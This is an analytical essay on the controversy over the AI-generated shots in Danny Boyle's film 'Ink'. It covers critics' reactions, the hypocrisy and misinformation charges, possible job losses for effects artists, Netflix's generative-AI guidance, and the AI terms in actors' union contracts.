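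### How large was the backlash?

The headlines suggest a bigger backlash than the evidence supports. According to Piwoński's headline, Toronto criticised Boyle heavily, but the event consisted of one question, some jeers and one shout. Tinney (2026), in *Danny Boyle Slammed After Revealing AI Use in His New Movie*, a story on the gossip site RadarOnline, describes "savage criticism" and quotes an unnamed film industry source at length. Much of what the source says is prediction that the news will disappoint people and that critics will ask why artists couldn't have made the images. An anonymous source on a gossip site is weak evidence that anyone in the industry was angry, though the arguments may still be good.

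Reviews are more useful because they carry the name of a critic or publication. In *‘Ink’ Skirts Ever Saying Anything Important*, Traves (2026) made the harshest comment on the images, calling them horrendous and comparing their odd movement to cheap product advertisements on Instagram. Other critics were milder, and some had no complaint.

| Critic | Published (2026) | Opinion of the film | Comment on the AI |
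|---|---|---|---|
| Crowther | 2 September | Exhilarating | Mentions it without complaint |
| Little White Lies | 2 September | Flashy and shallow | Calls the Thatcher jarring, in a brief aside |
| Zee | 16 September | Very good, until the question session raised doubts | Objects on principle |
| Traves | 22 September | Stunning to look at, with little to say | Ugly and not worth using |
| Flickering Myth | 14 October | Entertaining but too gentle | None |
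| One Mann's Movies | 15 October | Four stars out of five | Asks why Boyle bothered |
| Eggert | 3 November | Thrilling and well acted | A shortcut that invites accusations of hypocrisy |

Five of the seven critics complained about the AI. That probably overstates how common the complaint was, since a critic who mentions a controversy is easier to find than one who ignores it. The issue had little effect on most of the verdicts in the table. The two least enthusiastic reviews, by Little White Lies and Traves, mainly fault the film for lacking sharp commentary on Murdoch. Two of the critics who objected to the AI enjoyed the film anyway. Only Zee describes a change of opinion because of the AI.

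The controversy was still going in October. After a London press screening that month, the critic for One Mann's Movies found his colleagues divided about the film for several reasons, including its use of AI.

This coverage names no union, effects company or well-known film-maker as a critic of "Ink". It also contains no reply from Netflix or Graham, and The Canadian Press reports nothing from Pearce or O'Connell, who were sitting beside Boyle. Reporters may not have asked them. Guilds sometimes rebuke famous directors by name, however. In June 2026 The Express Tribune (2026) carried a statement in which the Art Directors Guild, an American union, accused Martin Scorsese of turning his back on the artists who had helped him. Scorsese had become an adviser to an AI company, Black Forest Labs, and discussed using its kind of software for storyboards, the drawings that plan a film's shots.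 A similar attack on Boyle would probably have attracted press attention. The guild had more reason to criticise Scorsese, because he was promoting the technology and its members make storyboards.

Boyle's news also reached people who were already angry about AI. At Cannes in May, the director Guillermo del Toro ended a public appearance by swearing at AI, and NDTV reported that the crowd gave him a standing ovation. Steven Soderbergh showed a documentary there about John Lennon's last interview, which has far more AI imagery than "Ink". In The A.V. Club's *Ruin a Beatles documentary with AI?*, the critic thought the images turned a bad film into an offensive one. The person who shouted in Toronto may have been reacting to all this as well as to the mice in Boyle's film.

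The record suggests the backlash was real but modest. It consisted of an awkward few minutes at one festival, several unhappy critics, and a lot of repetition by entertainment sites.

### Were the shots necessary?

The London critic asked "WHY bother?", arguing that a lookalike would have been enough for Thatcher and licensed footage for the Krays. Jordan Farley of GamesRadar+ similarly asked why Boyle couldn't hire effects artists to animate the photographs and build the mice.

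But film-makers don't normally have to prove that a technique was necessary. The London critic's favourite shot, which shows a passing tube train and briefly zooms in on O'Connell's and Pearce's faces, wasn't necessary, but Boyle wanted it. If a director may use 20 phones on a rig because he likes the result, it seems odd to allow him AI only when every other method has failed.

That reply works if AI is an ordinary tool, which the critics deny. People ask whether something was necessary when they think it does some harm. A production that floods a real village street for a scene will have to explain why it didn't use a studio tank, but it won't have to explain choosing a blue carpet over a green one. The argument that the AI shots weren't necessary therefore depends on another objection, such as that they take work from artists or use dead people's faces without permission. If they do either,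 the lack of a good reason makes them worse, but otherwise it is hardly a complaint.

Traves set the ethics aside and argued that the shots look bad and spoil a handsome film, so whatever Boyle gained from them was not worth it. Her objection doesn't depend on any view about jobs or consent, and Boyle's remarks about responsibility don't address it. Because she was judging these particular shots, better software or another week of repairs by hand might satisfy her completely. Neither would address Zee's objection, since Zee objected to the AI without having noticed it on screen.

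### Do small uses make larger ones normal?

Tinney's anonymous source conceded that 30 seconds of AI images doesn't make "Ink" an AI film, but said opponents fear that "normalization starts with precisely these apparently minor uses". Zee asked where film-makers should draw the line. Farley went furthest, suggesting that if a third "28 Years Later" film would be full of AI, it might be better left unmade. Boyle has said nothing to suggest that he plans to use AI that heavily.

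This argument requires that small uses of AI help bring about large ones, not just come before them, as they do with almost any technology. There are plausible ways this could happen. A respected director can make using AI less embarrassing for others. Crews can learn the software and look for other uses for it. Perhaps most importantly, a producer who has paid for an AI-generated mouse may base the next film's budget on that price, forcing the effects team to use AI.

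Boyle's own career offers a precedent. He used small digital cameras for "28 Days Later" when they were an eccentric choice for a feature film. Within little more than a decade, digital cameras had become standard for features. He didn't cause that change alone, but he helped show that audiences would accept it.

AI images had appeared on screen before "Ink", though. In 2023 Marvel opened its series "Secret Invasion" with AI-generated credits, which viewers called ugly and inaccurate. According to Verdict, Method Studios, which produced the credits, insisted that it had replaced no artists' jobs. Boyle gave a very similar assurance about actors. The backlash evidently didn't stop the practice. According to a 2026 GamesRadar+ headline, Netflix acknowledged using generative AI on 300 films and series that year alone. Some of those uses may never have reached the screen, but the number is large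 enough that the 30 seconds in "Ink" look like a result of normalisation rather than a cause.

The critics have a better point about the two conditions Boyle set at Telluride. "Respectfully" is vague, and the requirement to pay covers only actors, so a director could meet it while generating every street, crowd of animals and period photograph in a film. Boyle's conditions therefore don't address the worry that small uses of AI will lead to larger ones.

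Norms can also become stricter. Boyle says PETA's letter about "28 Days Later" put him off using live chimpanzees for good. This suggests that the slippery slope isn't inevitable, but it also gives the critics a reason to keep complaining, since a complaint changed his mind.

Piwoński warned that any admission of AI use can set off a row that goes well beyond what the software did, as already happens with video games, and that this may lead people to conceal their use of it. "Ink" fits his worry quite well, since the credits reportedly disclosed the AI, Boyle discussed it when asked, and some of the audience jeered. If he had left it out of the credits and said nothing, critics might still have spotted the AI Thatcher, but probably nobody would have asked about the mice.

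When critics treat a director's honest answer as an admission of guilt, they make the next director more tempted to stay silent. They can still object to the use of AI while giving a director credit for admitting it, and a rule requiring disclosure would remove much of the advantage of hiding it.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Eggert admired the film and saw it as an exposé of the biases and hunger for profit that damaged the press. He thought the use of AI was a similar shortcut taken for money, and that it raised doubts about the production's own righteousness. His comparison works only if Boyle condemned shortcuts taken for money and took one himself.

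Boyle condemned Murdoch and Lamb less than Eggert's summary implies. At Venice he said that the film "doesn't monsterise" Murdoch, who had seemed a breath of fresh air in a rigid society, and that he shared Murdoch's loathing of the British establishment. Balmer (2026) reported for Reuters that Boyle wanted viewers to enjoy the early part of the story and feel complicit in it before it turned dark. In his statement for La Biennale di Venezia, Boyle called The Sun "cheeky, irreverent, daring". Flickering Myth's London reviewer found the film almost too reverential towards Murdoch and Lamb. Most of the film's anger comes in a closing montage, which Crowther describes as running from the tabloids' treatment of Princess Diana to Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Donald Trump. Boyle seems to like rule-breakers and dislike what some of them led to, and his use of AI, a disreputable new tool, is at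 least consistent with that attitude.

The money motive is still a guess, although the budget seems to have been tight. Soap Central's *Danny Boyle warns AI could replace journalists* quotes Boyle saying that "we made it with not a lot of money", but he was talking about how hard the whole film had been to make, not about AI. Farley was also guessing when he bet that the production had not compensated the effects artists he believed AI had replaced. He made clear that this was a bet, but some retellings of the story do not.

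Even if saving money was the motive, the two shortcuts are very different. In the film, Lamb turns the kidnapping of a colleague's wife into front-page material. A cheaper mouse doesn't cause anyone that kind of harm or deceive the audience about anything that matters.

The photographs support the charge of hypocrisy better than the mice do, and in their case the charge doesn't depend on money. Tabloid editors use pictures of real people in whatever way suits the story, usually without asking. Boyle used at least one photograph of a real person, almost certainly Thatcher, and had software add movements that she had not made in front of that camera. The movements may be harmless, and a drama has more licence than a newspaper. But if "Ink" is partly about what the press does to people once it has their picture, this use of AI is closer to the film's subject than saving money on effects is.

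Every version of this charge is specific to Boyle and "Ink", so it gives no reason to object to another director using the same AI mice in a romantic comedy. It also doesn't affect whether the film's account of The Sun is accurate.

### Misinformation

Zee objected to what generative AI does outside the film. Boyle traces a media culture that depends on quick clicks back to The Sun, and generative AI now helps spread false information through that culture. Zee called the tool "inherently flawed" and could not see how using it fit the film's message. The film also tells viewers that its makers could not include the Fox News footage they wanted for the closing montage, which is ironic in a film that contains moving images no camera recorded.

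If the objection is that Boyle used the same software as people who spread lies, it would also apply to cameras, editing programs and printing presses, which propagandists use too. Boyle needed at least the first two to make "Ink". An AI-generated mouse in a newsroom doesn't lead anyone to believe something false.

Zee made a stronger point in admitting to not having noticed the AI. Viewers know that Guy Pearce is not Rupert Murdoch and that a historical drama invents dialogue, but they have no such warning when the film cuts to what looks like a record of the period. The Canadian Press reports that the animated photographs appear in a montage, and Crowther describes them alongside archive footage, where an audience would most reasonably assume that a moving picture of Thatcher is old film. Anyone who assumed that would come away with a false belief, though probably a trivial one, such as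 that she once turned her head a certain way. A false belief about what she said would be more serious, but no review describes an AI figure speaking.

A short caption beside the photographs would have removed most of this problem. It would also have interrupted a very fast film, which some directors would rather avoid. But leaving the caption out would be a choice about pace that the technology doesn't require.

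### Boyle's warning about AI journalists

Thirteen days before the Toronto session, Boyle had himself raised concerns about AI at the Venice press conference. He called journalism "one of the great uprights of any civilisation" and warned that technology companies would be able to replace journalists with cheaper, more efficient AI. He doubted that an AI journalist would speak truth to the power that had created it. In remarks quoted by Screen Daily, he said teachers were also at risk and added, "It's insane what we're doing." Dark Horizons and Tinney both mentioned this warning alongside his defence of AI in film.

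Much of the warning is about independence. A newspaper is useful partly because its reporters may publish things that powerful people want kept quiet. A company that builds an AI journalist decides how to train and instruct it, and can change every copy at once, so it would be unwise to count on that journalist to investigate the company. Human reporters also have owners to worry about. Traves mentions a scene in "Ink" in which Murdoch urges Lamb to support the Conservatives and Lamb brushes him off, because the paper depends on unions to print it. But an editor who disagrees with the owner can refuse, resign or take the story to a rival.

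Boyle can fear AI reporters and use AI-generated rodents without contradicting himself, because people rely on reporters, not visual effects, to hold Google to account.

The rest of his warning is harder to reconcile with the film. He spoke about people losing their places to something cheaper and more efficient, and he included teachers as well as journalists, without suggesting that teachers mainly exist to challenge the powerful. He called both professions supports that hold society up. He could say that effects artists are not supports in that sense, and most people would probably agree that a country needs teachers more than it needs effects artists. That would explain why he worries more about some jobs than others, but it would be little comfort to an artist whose work AI could now do. Farley suspected the same kind of replacement in the effects department, and Boyle's assurance in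 Toronto covered only actors. How inconsistent he was therefore depends largely on whether the AI shots in "Ink" took paid work from people other than actors.

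## Did the AI shots take work from anyone?

The AI shots in "Ink" may have taken a few weeks of work from visual effects artists. Nobody outside the production can tell, because Boyle hasn't said what he would have done without AI. In Toronto he gave an assurance only about actors, although The Canadian Press paraphrased him more broadly, saying he had been careful to think about potential job losses.

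Boyle's assurance doesn't cover effects artists or the archives that might have supplied film of Thatcher and the Krays. It is also unclear whether he was counting lookalikes, who are actors too. If the production would otherwise have hired one to play Thatcher, an actor lost a day or two of work and his statement is untrue.

### Who would have earned the money instead?

The effect on jobs depends on what the AI replaced, and the answer may differ from shot to shot.

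| Without AI, the production might have... | Who would have earned money | Effect of using AI instead |
|---|---|---|
| Built the shot in CG | Modellers, animators, lighting artists, compositors | Fewer hours for these artists, though one of them may have made the AI version |
| Hired a lookalike | The performer, make-up and costume staff, the camera crew | They lose a short booking, and the effects team gains some work |
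| Licensed archive film | The owner of the footage, and perhaps a researcher | The owner loses a fee, while the owner of the photograph may gain one |
| Left the shot out, or left the photograph still | Almost nobody | The AI operator and the software company gain, and nobody loses |

CG is the most likely alternative to AI for the mice, given Boyle's remarks about PETA. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the film has five mouse shots. Artists might need 15 working days to build a convincing CG mouse and four more days per shot to animate, light and composite it, for a total of 35 days. If an artist could generate and repair an AI mouse in two days per shot, the job would take 10 days, and the effects team would lose 25 days of work.

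That estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Online shops sell ready-made digital animals, and adapting one might take three days instead of 15. The CG version would then need 23 days, and the loss would fall to 13 days. If the director rejected most of the AI mice and an artist had to repaint the rest frame by frame, using AI might save no time.

Effects companies often agree a fixed price for a batch of shots. If AI then lets a freelancer on a daily rate finish early, the company keeps the saving and the freelancer is paid for fewer days. If the producer already knows that AI is cheaper and negotiates a lower price, the production keeps the saving. In both cases the artist has less paid work, even though the same person may have made the mouse with or without AI.

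The photographs are harder to judge. A lookalike would have been easiest to arrange during the 2025 shoot, when the crew, costumes and lights were already there. If Boyle thought of the shots later, while editing, he would have had to bring people back for a few seconds of film, and he might well have dropped the idea instead. He could still have used archive film at that stage. If the production animated licensed Getty pictures, as Crowther's review suggests, it may have paid a picture agency instead of a film archive.

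Boyle could also have shown the photographs as stills, as documentaries often do. That would have cost almost nothing beyond the licence, and compared with that option, using AI created a little work.

### "The Eternaut" and the shot nobody could afford

Better information is available about "The Eternaut", an Argentine science-fiction series released in 2025. It was the first Netflix title known to include final footage made with generative AI. Its makers wanted to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires but had already committed the budget elsewhere. Kevin Baillie, head of studio at Netflix's effects and research company Eyeline, told TheWrap that conventional effects would have cost about ten times as much and that only ten days were left before the deadline.

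Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, had announced the shot in July 2025, saying that it took a tenth of the usual time. The two men's matching figures are unaudited, and since one is for cost and the other for time, they may be separate estimates or one rounded number that both men repeated.

If Baillie's account is right, the sequence probably took very little work from anyone. If labour is proportional to cost, the AI version provided a tenth of the work of a conventional one. Artists gained that tenth if the producers would otherwise have cut the scene, but lost nine tenths if the producers would have found the money for a conventional collapse. On average, AI therefore reduced the amount of work only if the chance of a conventional version was above one in ten. The chance was probably lower, since the money was spent and there were ten days to go.

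The next production may be different, however, because a producer who has seen the cheap version can leave the expensive one out of the budget from the start, and then say truthfully that the production could never have afforded it. Simone Ferriani, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, argued in a 2025 interview with Armstrong for the university's website that once a technology has saved money, companies that first used it to help workers are tempted to replace them. He offered this as a lesson from history and gave no figures for film, but the worry is reasonable in an industry that watches costs so closely.

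Korean director Kang Yun-sung calculated that AI would cut the cost of his forthcoming film "The Gulf of Aden" by around 40%, according to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec* (2026). He said the saving came partly from replacing CG and other effects, and partly from a simpler and shorter shoot. Such a shoot means less work for camera crews, drivers and caterers, whom the argument about effects artists tends to leave out. Kang made the calculation to help finance the film, so the 40% is a projected saving rather than a final one.

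### Netflix's 300 titles

A year after "The Eternaut", Netflix (2026) told shareholders in a letter dated 16 July 2026 that its creative partners had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles that year, mostly in post-production. It named three: "Glory" from India, "Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri" from Brazil and "The American Experiment" from the United States. These productions used AI for complex sequences such as larger crowds, historical battles and the wide shots that introduce a place.

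Reports differ on what period Netflix's figure of about 300 titles made with generative AI covers. Lang (2026), in *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, took it to cover the first half of the year. In October, Sung Q Lee, a Netflix production executive, also said "about 300" at a festival event in Busan. The A.V. Club, relaying an article in The Hollywood Reporter, reported this as the total for the past few years, but put only the number in quotation marks.

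The letter is the better source because Netflix wrote it for investors and put the date in the sentence. Lee was most likely repeating the July number. A running total for 2026 should have risen by October, which may be why somebody said the number covered a longer period.

The number also covers very different kinds of use. Netflix counted work from the first concept to final delivery, so a title could qualify because a designer used AI to generate ideas for a set, even if no AI image reached the screen. Some of the 300 titles may not have come out yet. "Ink" is probably not among the 300, since Netflix didn't produce it and acquired its rights only that month.

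On Netflix's earnings call the same day, Sarandos said that "The American Experiment", a documentary series about the history of the United States, contains 17 minutes of "AI-enhanced footage", made twice as fast as previous options and at half the cost (Netflix, 2026). That is 34 times the 30 seconds in "Ink". "Enhanced" suggests that crews filmed some of the material and used AI to add to it, but Sarandos didn't explain how the two were combined.

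He also said that in "many of the cases" productions would otherwise have left out the key shots, because they had neither the money nor the time. In the letter, published before the call, the wording was "some cases". The difference matters because AI took no work from anyone when a shot would otherwise have been left out, but probably did when it only made the shot cheaper.

A shot can't fully count both as a saving and as something only AI made possible. If the makers of "The American Experiment" would never have made the 17 minutes by conventional means, AI saved them nothing by halving the conventional cost. If they would have made all 17 minutes anyway, the saving was real, and much of it would otherwise have gone to wages. AI probably replaced some conventional shots and made others possible.

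If labour falls in proportion to cost, 17 minutes at half the work per minute take as much labour as 8.5 conventional minutes, which is the break-even point. AI therefore increased the work by 70% if the production would otherwise have made five conventional minutes, and halved it if the production would have made all 17. Netflix has not published how many minutes were originally planned. Part of the AI budget also goes on software and computing, so labour may have fallen by more than half, which would put the break-even point below 8.5 minutes.

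An analyst on the call asked whether the savings would reduce Netflix's budget, or go into more programmes and better pay for talent. Sarandos said they would probably go into more programmes, and didn't mention pay. The budget is growing. Gerut (2026), in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary*, put content spending at $16.2 billion in 2024, $17.1 billion in 2025 and up to $20 billion in 2026. This growth makes it less likely that Netflix is using AI simply to make the same programmes with fewer people.

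But more spending doesn't guarantee more work for the people whose hours AI reduced. The extra money can go to sports rights or famous actors. It can also go to productions in other countries, which do little for an artist in London who has lost a month of work. Eyeline's chief executive told TheWrap that the company was expanding and hiring in India and South Korea.

Netflix's figures are useful because the company can see its own budgets. They show that AI has spread well beyond experiments and that executives expect it to save money. They don't show how many people worked on the shots, for how many days, or how many would have worked on them without AI. Netflix also chose the examples, and it had reason to choose flattering ones because it was trying to persuade investors that it spends their money well.

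### What employment figures can and can't tell

The Next Web reports a widely repeated forecast that generative AI could erase or absorb about 118,500 jobs in American film, television and animation by 2026, more than a fifth of the workforce. The same figure appears in a study that the consultancy CVL Economics published in January 2024 for the Animation Guild, a union, and other artists' groups. CVL surveyed 300 executives and managers in late 2023 about how they expected AI to affect work in their businesses, then combined their answers with employment data.

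The figure of 118,500 therefore reflects what managers expected before they had much experience of the technology. It includes jobs that companies would merge or reorganise, so it doesn't mean 118,500 people out of work. The forecast year has now arrived, but the figure is still a prediction rather than a count of jobs affected.

The same caution applies to a prediction by Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of the studio DreamWorks. The Next Web cites him as predicting that AI could wipe out 90% of animation artists' jobs. In November 2023 he said that a leading animated film, which used to take 500 artists five years, would need less than a tenth of that effort in three years, a period that has just ended. Netflix, at least, said in 2026 that its main animation studio would keep using traditional techniques, according to Lang, but it was also hiring for a separate unit to make short films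 and specials with generative AI.

Job losses are easier to find than their causes. In October 2026, Netflix announced plans to cut nearly 1,000 posts, about 6% of its workforce. Ortutay and Chapman (2026), in *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower*, reported that the company attributed the cuts to wider "organizational changes". They don't mention AI as a cause or break the posts down by occupation. Netflix had been praising the savings from AI three months earlier, but it was also replacing its head of content and facing slower growth, either of which could lead to job cuts.

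In Britain, much of the work disappeared before AI video was good enough for most professional use. The film and television union Bectu surveyed about 4,000 workers in February 2024, and 68% said they were not working, compared with 52% in a smaller survey that July. People without work may have been more likely to respond, and the surveys covered the whole industry, not just visual effects. Still, they show a severe slump more than a year before Netflix acknowledged its first AI shot.

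The pattern in Los Angeles was similar. FilmLA, the office that handles filming permits there, counted 36,792 days of location shooting in 2022 and 23,480 in 2024, a fall of 36%. Writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023, and studios had begun to order fewer series after years of rapid expansion. When studios film less, effects companies have fewer shots to work on, usually some months later.

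Technicolor, a large effects group that owned the London companies MPC and The Mill, collapsed in February 2025, putting about 440 British jobs at risk. Its management blamed a slow recovery from the pandemic, an expensive separation from its former parent company and the effects of the writers' strike. AI was not among the main causes it gave, though management might have had reasons to avoid blaming its own decisions. Because the collapse came in the same year as "The Eternaut", people could easily misread the job losses as a result of AI.

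Tax credits can make it hard to tell whether AI has taken work from effects artists, because they also move jobs between countries. Since January 2025, British effects work on qualifying films has earned a credit of 39%, compared with 34% for most other spending. On £1 million of work, the difference is worth £50,000 before tax. This encourages studios to send shots to London that they might otherwise have sent to Vancouver or Montreal. Effects employment in Britain could therefore rise even if AI reduced the work in each shot, and Canadian artists could lose jobs largely because of the credit.

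National statistics are too broad to show whether the AI shots took work from anyone. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics groups special effects artists and animators into one occupation, which also includes people who work on games and advertisements. Its main survey of employers leaves out the self-employed, an important group in a business that hires by the project. And an artist whose bookings fall from ten months a year to seven may still count as employed.

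A fairer test would compare people who faced the same slump but different amounts of AI. If, for example, paid hours fell by 20% for effects artists and by 15% for costume makers on the same group of productions, the shortage of productions could explain most of the effects artists' loss, and AI might explain the remaining five percentage points. Researchers would then have to check whether tax credits or outsourcing had affected the artists more than the costume makers.

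In August 2025, Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published a study of American payroll records covering millions of workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes affecting each employer as a whole. Older workers in the same occupations did not show the same decline. The clearest examples were software developers and customer service staff, so the 13% can't be applied to effects artists. But the study does suggest that losses may appear first among beginners, and a mouse in the corner of a room is the kind of task an effects company might give a beginner.

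These figures suggest that the industry was already losing work for other reasons and that AI may now be adding to the loss. None of them is a count of effects artists in Britain or the United States who lost work to AI, so they can't show how much of the decline AI caused, if any.

### From 30 seconds to thousands of shots

Under the assumptions in the mouse example, the AI shots in "Ink" took at most 25 days of work from effects artists, or about a ninth of a 220-day working year. Losing that work could matter to a freelancer who needed the booking, but it wouldn't put an effects company out of business. The loss could be larger if the photographs also replaced CG work or a lookalike, and it could be zero if Boyle would otherwise have done without the shots.

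Lost work adds up quickly when many productions make the same choice. If each of Netflix's 300 titles had displaced 25 days of work, the loss would be 7,500 days, or about 34 full-time years. At an average of 250 days, which is conceivable for titles with battles and crowds, it would be about 340 years. The 300 titles represent only about half a year at one company. But some used AI for shots they would otherwise have cut, and the work on those shots should be subtracted from the loss. With enough such shots, the overall effect could even be a gain in work.

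This is why Boyle could be right that his film did little harm while effects artists are also right to worry. Each production may save only a few weeks of work, and no director has to decide to cut a job. But over a year's bookings, an effects company may need eight artists instead of ten, and not replace the next two who leave.

Boyle could settle the much smaller question about "Ink" fairly easily if the production published its original plan for the AI shots, any price quotes for making them another way, and the number of days people spent on the versions in the film. The effects team probably lost work if the plan included a budget for CG mice, and probably gained some if the mice were a late idea with no budget.

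## What do Netflix, the unions and the Oscars allow?

Netflix, the actors' unions and the Oscars all allow film-makers to use generative AI. Their conditions are strictest when the software imitates a performer and much looser when it creates something like a mouse. None of them has a general rule that film-makers must tell the audience they used AI.

### Netflix's guidance

*Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* (Parisi, 2025) reports that Netflix issued guidance for film-makers, production partners and effects suppliers in August 2025. That version still seems to be current. The guidance covers people making something for Netflix, but Netflix bought the American rights to "Ink" only after the shoot, so the film's makers may never have had to follow it. A buyer can ask how a finished film was made and require the producers to promise that they cleared the rights,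 but the terms of this sale aren't public. The guidance is still a useful test of the AI shots, because it is detailed and Netflix will be showing them.

Productions must tell their Netflix contact about any intended use of generative AI. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reproduces five conditions for them to check:

- The output doesn't copy recognisable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
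- The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's material.
- Where possible, the tool runs in a secure business environment.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished film.
- AI doesn't replace or generate performances, or work covered by a union, without consent.

If a use meets all five conditions, telling Netflix may be enough. If it fails one, or the producer is unsure, the producer has to ask Netflix and may need written approval. The fourth condition requires producers to ask permission to use AI in a finished film, but doesn't ban it. Written approval is compulsory when the output will be in the finished film, or when it involves an actor's likeness, personal data or somebody else's intellectual property.

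Netflix also requires explicit approval before a production puts unreleased scripts or images, or personal details of the cast and crew, into an AI tool. A production needs legal clearance to train or fine-tune a model on the work of artists or performers. Netflix gives the example of training a model on an artist's past pictures to imitate their style.

These rules mostly concern what the production itself does, and a production that rents a model isn't training it, even if the company that made the model trained it on footage from the internet. Netflix also published a chart of example uses, which the blog post *AI Might be a Threat that Computer-Generated Graphics Have Not Been* (2025) reproduces. The chart lists "using unowned training data", such as celebrity faces and copyrighted art, among the uses that need review. It is unclear whether that includes the data a rented model was trained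 on. If it doesn't, the guidance offers very little to the photographers and camera crews whose images of mice were used to train the model.

### The photograph and the mouse

If Netflix had commissioned "Ink", the production would have had to work through these points for each kind of AI shot:

| Point to check | Animated photograph of Thatcher | Generated mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Netflix | Yes | Yes |
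| Use in the finished film | Needs written approval | Needs written approval on a strict reading, though the chart is more relaxed about background items |
| Real person's likeness | A dead public figure, so "appropriate permissions" | None |
| Somebody else's material | The photographer's or agency's picture | None, unless the mouse resembles a famous cartoon one |
| Confidential material put into the tool | Probably none | Perhaps a frame of the unreleased film |
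| Risk that viewers take it for a real record | High beside archive footage | None that matters |

Getting the permissions is difficult because Netflix doesn't specify who can give them for a dead politician, and the answer depends partly on the law. A licence from a picture agency might allow the production to alter the photograph, but it wouldn't necessarily include permission to use Thatcher's face.

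Netflix also tells productions to avoid content that viewers could mistake for real events, people or statements. Its example is a fake news segment in which a real journalist delivers an invented statement, even if the segment only plays in the background. The AI shots of Thatcher blinking and turning her head invent much less, but they apparently appear alongside archive film, so someone at Netflix could reasonably have asked for a caption or a distinct visual style.

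Netflix's instructions aren't entirely consistent, even for the mice, which should be an easy case. The main text requires written approval for anything AI-generated in the finished film, while the chart lets productions "use judgment" about signs, posters and other background items unless they matter to the story. TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators* reports that Netflix wants to hear early about everything AI-generated on screen, including in the background. A careful producer would report the mice and request approval at the same time.

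Netflix Japan used AI to generate background images for the short film "Dog and Boy" in January 2023, according to Cartoon Brew. That was more than two years before "The Eternaut", which is usually described as Netflix's first use of AI in finished footage.

The mouse may need more care than the photograph in one respect, because an artist placing it in the newsroom might upload a frame of the unreleased film, perhaps with Jack O'Connell in it. That frame would be confidential on a Netflix production, whereas a press photograph of Thatcher has probably circulated for decades.

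These rules depend on people telling Netflix the truth. In Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*, Lezama, a copyright lawyer, said that the guidance would work only as well as production partners complied with it. The rules extend to subcontractors, but a small effects company could generate a mouse with AI, deliver it as CG and probably never be questioned about it.

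### Which actors' agreement would cover "Ink"?

Most British productions hire actors under agreements between Equity, the British performers' union, and Pact, the trade body for independent producers. Equity's general secretary, Paul W Fleming, claimed in remarks carried by InPublishing that 90% of film and television is made under them. The coverage of "Ink" doesn't mention which agreement it used, but the film was shot in the UK with a British company, House Productions, so it was probably made under one of these.

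If so, its actors had little collective protection against AI. Equity and Pact had last negotiated the agreements in 2021, according to Screen Daily, well before image-to-video models were good enough for a feature film. C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) reports that Equity considers its new AI terms the first collective ones in UK film and television. So actors on a 2025 shoot had to rely on their individual contracts and the general law.

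Equity was offered new terms after threatening to disrupt filming. In an indicative ballot in December 2025, 99% of those voting said they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set, on a turnout of 75%. The November 2026 offer covers performers' digital likenesses and includes what Equity calls safeguards to "prioritise human creativity", according to *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026). Nearly 8,000 members still had to vote on the offer, in a ballot that closed on 30 November, so the headline was premature. Even if they accepted it, the deal would come more than a year after Boyle had hired his cast.

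An American contract may also have applied to some of the actors. SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, expects its members to work only for producers who have signed its terms, wherever in the world they film, and Pearce has worked in Hollywood for decades. The 2023 terms would have covered a 2025 shoot. The current contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections* (2026) reports that 91.42% voted in favour of it, but *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) puts turnout at only about 19% of eligible members.

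### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

The American terms also matter in Britain. Wiggin's *AI and the creative industries* (2026) reports that Equity responded to them by saying it would accept nothing less than the "global industry standard". The terms distinguish copies of real performers from invented performers. The details below come from the *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), which the Association of Talent Agents prepared for agents before the vote.

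A digital replica is a computer-made likeness of a real person's face, body or voice. Producers need an actor's consent to create one for a film the actor is working on. The new contract makes clear that they need this consent even if they build the replica from footage shot for the film instead of scanning the actor. This closes a gap, since an image-to-video model needs only one good frame.

Producers can make some alterations without asking the actor again, provided the changes stay within what the actor performed or recorded, or what the script contained. A script now counts only if the actor had received it by the last day of performing the scene. If an actor playing a reporter says "Hold the page" and the editor wants "Print it" months later, the producer can't add the new line to the script and then argue that it was scripted.

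Sometimes a replica already exists, perhaps because the actor had it made. Before the 2026 contract, a producer needed the actor's consent to use one, but they could agree on any fee. The contract now requires a fee of at least the normal minimum for a day's acting. It also entitles the actor to residuals, the payments for later showings of a film, if a live performance of the same kind would have earned them.

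A "Synthetic" is an AI-generated figure that passes for a human performer but doesn't resemble any identifiable one. Producers have to notify the union and bargain before using a Synthetic in a role for which they haven't hired anyone. They have also agreed that they don't intend to give one a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, beyond what either a person or a digital replica could have brought. If a producer breaks these promises, the union can seek damages greater than the wages an actor would have earned.

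The AI Thatcher doesn't fit either category well. The replica rules protect performers, and Thatcher was a politician. A Synthetic has to give the impression of a performer in a role, while an animated photograph in a montage gives the impression of old news film. If Boyle had shown an AI Thatcher walking into Murdoch's office and arguing with him, a union would have had a good case that it took a part from an actor. That case is much weaker for a few seconds of footage with no reported dialogue. The rules don't cover the mice, because the producers' promises concern human roles.

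Boyle's condition is that film-makers should pay actors if they replace them with "AI embodiments". This is broader in one way than the contract's replica terms, which require payment to the actor whom the software copies. A Thatcher lookalike who never got the job can't claim a replica fee because the film contains no replica of her, although she may be the person who lost work.

### What effects workers have

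Effects artists don't seem to have comparable protection in Britain. Bectu represents film crews, including visual effects workers, and negotiates crew pay and hours with Pact. But effects artists mostly work for separate companies, so an agreement with the film's producer doesn't automatically cover them. Protections for a person's likeness don't help them either, because an AI image of a mouse doesn't show the artist's face.

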